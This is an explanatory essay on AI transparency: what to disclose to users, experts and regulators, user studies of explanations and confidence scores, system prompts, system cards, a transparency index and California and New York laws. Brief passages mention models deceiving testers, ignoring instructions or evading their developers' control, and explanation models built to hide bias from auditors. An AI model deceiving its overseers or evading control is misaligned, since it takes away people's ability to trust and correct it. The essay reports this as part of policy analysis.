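# Reasonable transparency for AI systems: what to disclose, to whom, and how users and experts can check it together

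## What transparency means for AI and what makes it reasonable

Transparency in artificial intelligence means making information about an AI system available to people who can use it to judge or challenge the system. The information may concern the system's training data, how it turns inputs into outputs, how often it is wrong, or just the fact that somebody is using it. Calls for transparency multiplied in the late 2010s, when banks, employers, courts and public agencies took up machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from many past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a review of 84 ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. But people do not always mean the same thing by the word, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s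 AI Problem* reports "little consensus on what algorithmic transparency actually means".

Reasonable transparency means matching disclosure to what each audience can do with the information, the risk at stake, and the harm that disclosure could do. Full openness is a poor standard because some of what developers know is commercially valuable, some would help people cheat the system, and much would mean nothing to most readers.

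### One refused loan, several audiences

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because a credit model it bought from a software company gave the application a low score. The applicant wants to know what counted against them, whether any of it was wrong, and what would have to change. An auditor checking the bank for discrimination wants thousands of past applications with their scores and outcomes, because one person's reasons are of little use for that check. Ideally, the auditor could also run altered applications through the model to see how the score changes. A rival software company would like the code and training data, which it could use to build a competing product, but the applicant could do almost nothing with the code.

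The parties in this story appear throughout the law and research on AI. The software company is the developer, which builds the model. The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or decisions. The loan officer who reads the score is a user, someone who uses an AI system but didn't build it. The applicant is an affected person, someone judged by a system they do not operate. The auditor is an expert, meaning an outside researcher, auditor or official with the skill to test an AI system. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand answers from the companies. The user and the affected person are usually the same individual with a chatbot, but usually different people in lending, hiring and welfare, where careless wording can leave the affected person out of a protection. In early drafts of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial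 intelligence, "user" meant an organisation like the bank, so a duty to be transparent towards users did not cover the applicant.

These parties can give one another disclosure, explanations or access. Disclosure means handing over information, either publicly or in confidence. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Access means being able to test or inspect a system oneself instead of relying on what its developer says. Writers often conflate these, and *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Buiten, 2019) explicitly treats "transparency" and "explanation" as interchangeable. This is a problem because the three fail in different ways. An explanation can be false, a disclosure can be accurate but unreadable, and access is useless to someone without the time or skill to run tests.

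*Accountable Algorithms* (2016) points out that a credit application may well contain the applicant's gender, or an address from which a lender could infer race or religion, although the law bars lenders from using much of that information. If the lender discloses only what went in and what came out, nobody can tell whether gender or race contributed to one person's refusal. An expert with access to the system can run a broad range of test inputs through it, which can expose some kinds of discrimination.

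### Three sources of opacity

Sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* gives the most widely used account of why AI systems are opaque. It identifies three causes: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the scale at which machine learning operates. Addressing one cause can leave the others unchanged.

Secrecy means that a company could show how its system works but chooses not to, sometimes with the backing of trade secret law. In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) distinguishes "real" secrecy (a lock or password), legal secrecy (a duty to keep quiet) and obfuscation, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". It is remediable because people created it and can undo it. The remedy is a duty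 to disclose, set by statute or contract, but such duties have gaps. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that freedom of information laws in the United States do not directly cover the private companies that sell AI to public agencies, so even a technically simple system can be closed to the people it affects.

Publishing more information about a system doesn't help people who lack the skill to understand it. Teaching more people to read code would help a little, but the philosopher Amber Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests a more practical route. Patients cannot follow a specialist's full reasoning without similar training, but it is still reasonable for them to rely on it. Ross argues that people mostly want transparency as a stand-in for trustworthiness, and that an opaque system may be ethically acceptable if there are other grounds for trusting it. The analogy is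 good but limited, because patients' trust in doctors rests on licensing, second opinions and the threat of a lawsuit, and a credit model has nothing equivalent until an expert has been able to examine it.

Scale also makes models hard to understand. A model may combine hundreds or thousands of features of an application, each changing the score slightly, so that even the engineers who built it may be unable to say what any one feature contributed. Removing race from the data does not rule out racial bias, because a model can reach much the same judgment from a postcode and the name of a university. Disclosure laws and statistics courses do not solve this problem. It helps to test the system's behaviour from outside, choose a simpler model, or keep machine learning out of that decision. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a simpler model loses. Buiten expects a trade-off between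 a model's power and how well anyone can explain it, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that there is no evidence of a loss in criminal justice.

COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows why it is useful to identify the source of a system's opacity. The company that owns it treats its calculations as trade secrets, so defendants faced secrecy before any mathematical difficulty. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica partly got around this by comparing scores with what people later did. *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) recounts their finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher-risk. This finding about outcomes could not show how the program arrived at its scores.

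### Disclosing less, and making it useful

The idea that disclosure can be limited and still do its job is older than the argument about AI. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a study of research data by Britain's national academy of science, starts from the view that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se". It asks for "intelligent openness" instead, which sets four requirements:

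- **Accessible:** people can readily find the data.
- **Intelligible:** those who want to scrutinise the data can understand them, which means presenting them differently to different audiences.
- **Assessable:** recipients can judge how reliable the claims are, including who made them, who paid, and whether they rest on evidence or speculation.
- **Usable:** others can reuse the data, often for a new purpose, because enough background information comes with them.

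Corporate disclosures most easily miss the third requirement. If the bank in the example announced that its model is right 95 per cent of the time, people could find and understand the figure, but they couldn't assess it without knowing what the bank counted as an error and whose applications it tested.

The Royal Society's main example is an outbreak of *E. coli* that began in Hamburg in May 2011, infected about 4,000 people and killed more than 50. Scientists in Shenzhen and Hamburg released a draft genome of the strain under an open licence. Other researchers assembled it within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports on it within a week. The release worked because specialists on four continents were ready to use it. The patients could not have understood the same file, and according to the study, serving a lay audience takes far more effort than serving specialists.

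*An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind the study, states that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet the four criteria, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. The study accepted limits on openness to protect commercial value, privacy, safety and security. The incentive to share does not carry over well from science to AI, because researchers can earn credit when others reuse their data, while AI developers who share mostly face more competition.

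Pasquale applied a similar idea to companies. Under what he calls "qualified transparency", companies disclose information with limits on who receives what, rather than publishing everything or nothing. According to Larsson and Heintz, Larsson reads the proposal as a call for supervisory authorities to develop their own methods for governing algorithms. Pasquale regards transparency as "an interim step on the road to intelligibility" and warns that banks have responded to disclosure rules with increasingly complex transactions. He wants regulators to limit such complexity where it brings little gain in efficiency.

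For systems that people would try to cheat, such as software that picks tax returns for inspection, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky made the narrower suggestion of showing the workings only to a trusted pool of experts. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) calls this "pretty banal". The principle is banal, but it is harder to choose the experts and make sure they can act on what they find.

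Buiten argues that "AI" is too vague a term to base a legal duty on, so the duty should follow the specific ways a system can go wrong: skewed training data, tests that do not resemble real conditions, or an unsuitable decision model. A program that detects skin cancer may do worse for patients with darker skin if it was trained mostly on pictures of white skin, and anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know that far more than they need the code. The information also has to suit its legal purpose. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent needs to know where the system failed, which a record of harmful outputs does not show. A discrimination claim may need much less. In some American employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender are enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The employer then has to defend the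 result, so the claimant does not need to see inside the model.

Buiten would accept the drawbacks of transparency when a decision greatly affects someone other than the person making it. These drawbacks include extra engineering time, a heavier burden on small companies, and perhaps some loss of accuracy. The weakness of any such risk-based rule is that someone has to know the risk beforehand, and often only the developer does.

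### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They want critics to examine the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. In the loan case, critics would ask who chose the cut-off score and whether anyone at the bank reads appeals. Kemper and Kolkman similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that an algorithm can be held to account only if it has a critical audience.

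There is evidence for this in American health insurance. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm linked to refusals of care. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 appealed a refusal, but roughly nine in ten of the appealed refusals were reversed. The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates the error rate across all refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even so, the two figures together would alert a regulator, and publishing them would not have revealed any code.

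Walmsley distinguishes "outward" transparency, which covers the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, from "functional" transparency, which covers the system's inner workings and is often much harder to get. Where functional transparency is unavailable, he argues, people should at least be able to contest the output. That is sensible, but hardly any of the nH Predict patients contested theirs, although they could. A right to challenge therefore seems to need some disclosure too, if only of how often challenges succeed.

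Other critics think the retreat from openness has already gone too far, because explanation has replaced disclosure. As models became too complicated to read, policymakers stopped asking for documents, data and code and began asking for understandable accounts of what the system does, which the developer writes. The technical tools make this problem worse, because many of them explain a model by building a second, simpler one that imitates it but may weigh the factors differently or use other factors altogether. Two methods applied to the same decision can produce different reasons, so the developer can choose which to present. Researchers have also built explanation models that hide a bias from an auditor. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so a separate explanation would be unnecessary.

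These critics can answer that even if ordinary people cannot read code, others can examine it for them. Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm in childcare benefit decisions, and it disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. Some of the wrongly accused went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not see the algorithm's inputs. The families would have gained little from the raw material themselves, but journalists, members of parliament and researchers could have used it on their behalf. Disclosure can still be matched to its audience, but at least one audience must get material that the developer has not summarized or simplified, and the developer cannot be the only judge of what each audience can use.

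### A test in four questions

Four questions follow from these arguments, and they apply to any proposed disclosure about an AI system:

1. What decision does the information serve?
2. Who can act on it?
3. What does disclosing it cost?
4. Would a narrower disclosure do as well?

The refused applicant has to decide whether to correct a mistake in the file, change something and reapply, or appeal. A short list of the main factors, the data behind them and the route to an appeal helps with all three, and costs the bank little. The applicant could do nothing with a letter that gave only the score. Rudin has pointed out that a person who gets out of debt to improve a credit rating has done what the lender wanted, so lenders have less reason to worry that applicants will game the score.

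The auditor has to decide whether refusals fall unfairly on one group. The auditor can answer most of that question by examining past applications with their outcomes and submitting altered ones. The bank can fairly insist on confidentiality, because the records hold other customers' personal data and a dishonest tester with unlimited queries might copy the model. Source code would be less useful to the auditor at the start, and disclosing it would be a greater burden on the developer. If the tests reveal a disparity that nobody can explain, the answer to the fourth question changes, and the auditor has a good case for seeing the model itself.

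The competitor could use nearly everything the bank might disclose, but not to decide whether the bank treats people properly, so it has no claim of its own to the information. Competitors can still read whatever the public reads, which is a reason for the bank to publish refusal rates, error rates and the results of appeals. Reporters and consumer groups can act on these figures, and nobody could rebuild the model from them.

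## What information users want and can act on

Chatbot users mostly want to know whether an answer is right and what happens to their data. Developers can try to help them judge an answer by adding sources, explanations or confidence scores, and researchers have tested all three. Links to sources have helped people somewhat. Users want confidence scores and seldom see them, but the scores have so far not led to better decisions.

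### What users want and what they think they get

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They compared 250 ordinary users of generative AI with 94 "builders", who develop models or put them into products, and 56 policymakers. The survey covered 13 features that an AI tool might offer. Users could meet six of these while using the tool:

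- a label marking text as AI-generated
- an explanation in plain language
- a confidence rating
- usage limits, meaning a statement of what the system should and should not be used for
- citations of sources
- the system prompt, which is the set of hidden instructions that a deployer gives a model

The other seven concern how companies run and check the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to complain or ask for a review.

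Each person rated how important a feature was from 1 to 5, then answered whether an AI tool they used had it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which an average of 4 becomes 75. To calculate the gap, they subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, leaving out everyone who didn't know. The three groups rated the features almost equally important, at 82 to 84 points, but availability averaged 47 per cent among users, 60 per cent among policymakers and 65 per cent among builders. The average gap was 35.6 points for users, 23.0 for policymakers and 19.4 for builders. These averages come from the note to the paper's chart of the 13 features; the main text gives average gaps of 35, 22 and 17.

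The gap is useful for comparing groups, but its size means little because it subtracts a share of people from an average rating. It also reflects what people have noticed, not just what companies provide. For example, 80 per cent of builders but 66 per cent of users said that privacy information was available, although anyone can open a privacy policy. On independent audits, 121 of the 400 could not say either way. Answers to a simpler question, without this subtraction, point in the same direction. In that question, 28 per cent of users said current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 49 per cent of policymakers and 53 per cent of builders.

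Only 29 per cent of users, compared with 73 per cent of builders, knew of or had used system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and risks. The figure for the public is probably lower, because the sample was not random. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the other 110 through their own professional networks. All spoke English, 36 per cent lived in the United States and 32 per cent in South Africa, and more than half used generative AI every day. The policymakers came mostly from the researchers' contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, so they may know more about AI documentation than most officials.

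Users, builders and policymakers all put accuracy and privacy first when asked what matters most in using AI. A third of policymakers also prioritized knowing whether AI was involved at all, but only about one in seven users and builders did. Lawmakers who focus on AI labels are therefore providing information that users care about less than policymakers do.

### How the stakes change what people want

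Everyone in the survey considered a chatbot's answer to a harmless question about where the magnetic north pole is, and picked the three kinds of extra information they would find most useful. The users then did the same for a question about the causes of a headache that had lasted more than four hours. The share choosing usage limits rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Sources stayed near the top, at 72 and 74 per cent.

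Higher stakes probably explain part of that rise, but the wording of the usage limit also changed. In the first case, it was that the system was for educational study support and not for final academic claims, which is of little use to someone curious about the pole. In the second, it was a warning not to use the system for diagnosis or treatment, with advice to consult a medical professional. People may have chosen the second statement more often because it was more useful.

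The kind of decision also mattered. In their second scenario, builders had to choose between AI models for a product, and the share who put at least one governance feature in their top three rose from 56 to 77 per cent. Users rated independent audits as important elsewhere in the survey, but only 4 per cent chose them in the headache scenario, where a person can't do much with an audit report.

A larger survey also found that what users want to know depends on the topic. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 American AI users when it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure of its answer. Seventy-nine per cent called it important for health advice, 77 per cent for legal matters, and 42 per cent for role-playing and games. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways these users checked answers. They more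 often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

### Whether the information improves decisions

Evidence that more information can make people worse at catching errors predates today's chatbots. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model worked, including how much each factor added to the price, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

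In experiments on apartment pricing, people who saw the workings of a model with only two factors were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. The model greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see its workings corrected these errors less than people who could not, probably because of information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. A bank might therefore help its loan officers more by flagging unusual applications than by displaying every weight in its credit model, although the people in these experiments were not professionals.

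**Explanations and sources.** In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions and prepared answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. The explanations were paragraphs of supporting facts, which many people in an earlier part of the study mistook for accounts of how the model had reached its answer.

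The table shows how often people's final answers were correct. The two overall columns are averages of the first two. The last column assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot's answers the same way, which the experiment did not test.

| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, if the AI is right half the time | Overall, if the AI is right nine times in ten |
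|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, but people still accepted 68.2 per cent of the wrong answers, down from 78.2 per cent.

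The best design depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how much harm results when a user accepts an error. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources leads to more correct decisions once the chatbot is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, which is a low threshold. But the explanation also makes the chatbot's errors harder to catch. This hardly matters for film recommendations, but for drug doses a developer might reasonably prefer to show the sources alone.

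Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had links but didn't open them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people are probably more likely to click. The links in the study were also all real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim.

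People also missed errors that were in plain view. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. People still agreed with the chatbot in 69.7 per cent of the cases where its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent where a wrong explanation was consistent.

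Software can do some of this checking. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments with citations that link each claim about a dataset to the steps and results behind it. Users see these by hovering over the claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. When the software also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated wrong claims as less accurate than people who saw the underlying code or no explanation did. The experiments measured only these ratings, and a user who spots a wrong claim may still not know how to correct it.

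**Confidence scores.** Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had a high or low confidence mark, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

People who saw such a mark rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The mark was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, yet it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, perhaps because nobody had to act on the answer.

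Interviews with eight users also suggest that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched the source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A score will mislead many users unless the developer explains what it measures.

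Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured people's decisions as well as their impressions. They gave 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on the words the model was least sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

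None of the three displays improved accuracy. People with no uncertainty information were right 65.7 per cent of the time and the other groups between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the displays did change behaviour. Word highlighting raised agreement with the chatbot from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. When shown scores for each step, people opened a link on 31.8 per cent of questions, down from 55.7 per cent, and they also searched the web less. Some people seem to have studied the scores instead of checking the answer.

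With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The confidence scores were also often poor, because language models tend to report high confidence even when they are wrong, and displaying the scores differently can't fix that. The result is therefore evidence against showing unreliable scores, but it doesn't show whether reliable ones would help.

All these chatbot experiments concern whether users believe an answer. Users also decide which tool to use, what personal information to type in and when to see a doctor instead. Privacy information and usage limits are relevant to those decisions and may be easier to act on than a confidence score. For example, someone who learns that a company keeps users' chats can leave out their name without understanding the model. None of these experiments tested whether people do so.

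### What users want to know about system prompts

A model gives its system prompt priority over what the user types. The prompt can set the chatbot's tone, forbid certain subjects or tell it which values to favour, and a company can change it in minutes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and hateful posts and the company blamed unauthorised changes to the prompt. Within a week xAI had deleted an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, added a similar one and made further edits. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI publishes its prompts. Most companies don't publish theirs, and many instruct their models to keep them secret.

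Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people after showing them examples of real prompts. Of these, 68 per cent definitely wanted some transparency about prompts, and another 21 per cent wanted it in some situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice or refuses a request that seems innocent. Their main reasons were to be able to trust the system and to learn what it can do and what it is restricted from doing. Respondents most often wanted to see the information at first use (60 per cent), after an update (55 per cent) and in the settings menu (55 per cent).

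The full prompt was the most popular format (27 per cent), followed by a summary (23 per cent). Participants tended to prefer a summary at the start of a chat and the full text in the settings, which suggests that a company should offer both. Most accepted that publishing prompts could create security problems (73 per cent) and that it could help people misuse the system (57 per cent). Most also wanted some influence over prompts (79 per cent), but only 8 per cent wanted to edit them freely.

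These figures probably overstate how much people care, because the researchers had just explained system prompts and respondents gave up nothing by saying they would like to see them. When Smith and colleagues made people choose their three most useful features, only 17 per cent of the whole sample included system prompts for the magnetic pole question, and 9 per cent of users did for the headache question.

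In some cases, a user could still act on the information. Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends running shoes that cost more than the customer's stated limit. The customer would like to know whether the shop has told the chatbot to favour expensive brands. One sentence would be enough to decide whether to look elsewhere, without hundreds of lines about formatting and tools. But the shop would be writing that sentence about itself, so someone outside the shop should be able to check it against the full prompt.

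### Can users make use of technical information?

Companies could cite much of this evidence to argue that giving technical information to users is pointless. Few users know that system cards exist, people who saw a model's workings caught fewer of its large errors, and detailed uncertainty scores did not help anyone answer medical questions. A company that believed this might publish only a short notice for users.

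The usual reply is that the information was written for someone else. Smith and colleagues argue that documentation suits the technical people who shaped it, and their results give this view some support. Users who had heard of system cards rated the cards' usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders, though a score of 69 suggests that these users still found them useful. The apartment experiments also support the reply, since adding one note removed most of the harm done by showing the model's workings.

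The reply is only partly right. The explanation about Brazil was in plain English and could be refuted with simple arithmetic, yet most people accepted explanations like it. Villavicencio and colleagues designed their displays for ordinary readers and still found no gain in accuracy. Rewriting a technical document in simpler words may achieve little if readers still have to find the problem themselves. The more promising designs directed readers to something specific to check, such as an unusual apartment or a claim contradicted by its own evidence. None of these studies tested a system card rewritten in this way, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for one.

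Even if it failed, that would not justify withholding the technical version, which outside experts can still use on users' behalf. Smith and colleagues warn against treating users' low awareness of system cards as a reason to publish less.

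## What developers publish and what the law makes them publish

Outside experts can study technical information on users' behalf only if developers release it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, release most of this information in safety frameworks and system cards. Until recently, nearly all of this disclosure was voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make some of it compulsory, but much of the information they require goes to officials rather than the public.

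### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework sets out in advance which severe risks a developer will test for, which test results would count as dangerous, and how the developer will respond to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and revised it in February 2026. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds.

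A system card describes how one model performed. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. System cards usually also cover what the model can do, how often it gives harmful answers, whether it deceived testers or ignored its instructions, and which safeguards the company added. Readers also need the framework to understand what follows from the card's results.

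The developer writes both documents, chooses most of the tests and can change the framework later. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

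System cards can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how the company enforced its usage rules, with automated filters, human reviewers, warnings and suspensions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the card for OpenAI's later model o3 had far less on enforcement. They also found that system cards generally leave out basic facts about the model, such as its size and design.

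### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities try to measure these gaps with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. One is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result.

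The researchers asked companies to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The 13 companies averaged 41 points. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), mainly sell to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The table shows the average share of indicators that companies met on some of the main topics.

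| Topic | Average | What the indicators ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | Size, languages and subjects of the training data |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Computing | 26% | Hardware, energy and water used in training |
| Impact | 29% | Which products, companies and governments use the model |
| Risks | 32% | Which risks the developer tested for, and the results |
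| Capabilities | 40% | What the developer trained the model to do, and test results |
| Acceptable use | 69% | What users may not do, and how the company enforces this |
| Release | 69% | Terms of use, change logs and risk thresholds |

Companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about their risks and safeguards. Twelve of the 13 disclosed tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three disclosed whether their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

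Privacy is among users' top concerns, but the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not disclose whether and how each company removes a person's data from its training material when that person requests deletion.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes in the Index. Only nine companies appear in both editions. Their average, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 55 to 49, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop comes from the change in which companies were scored. The test also became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. A company could earn a point in 2024 with a vague description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

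Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports to Stanford CRFM's index also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to the project's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

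The previous edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), also provides evidence that such disclosure is possible. Of its 100 indicators, 96 were each met by at least one developer, although no single developer scored above 85. IBM's later score of 95 on a harder test strengthens this evidence. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and its customers are businesses that want assurances about data and risk. A company with a far more expensive model and a consumer chatbot may lose more and gain less from the same disclosures.

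The researchers check only whether a company has published something specific enough to earn each point. They don't inspect the company, so a high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe or that the disclosures are true. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because the form prompted them to reveal things that no outsider could have found. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part.

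### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down fully, and incident reports within 72 hours. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 draws on their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill takes "a very light-touch approach".

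SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because this threshold is fixed, more efficient training can produce equally capable models that fall below it. The law places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies.

**What they publish.** A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

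- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- chooses safeguards and decides whether they are good enough for release
- uses outside evaluators
- protects the model from theft
- responds to serious incidents
- manages risks from using the model inside the company

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

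Every covered developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so companies that already published good system cards had little new to write.

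SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, as would an unfair credit model. SB 53 does not require developers to describe their training data, which a separate California law, AB 2013, covers.

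**What they tell the state in confidence.** Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model for months before it publishes anything about it. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

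1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

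California's public records law does not give the public access to these reports. From 2027, the office is to publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

**Redactions and penalties.** A company may remove passages from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A large developer can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, making a materially false statement, or not following its own framework. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties.

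SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. This is a serious weakness because the law otherwise relies on companies to describe themselves, and employees are often the only people who can tell that a public statement is false.

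### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first differed considerably from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. *The new frontier*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the amended act as bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California". The main remaining differences are a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. New York's act also has no whistleblower provisions.

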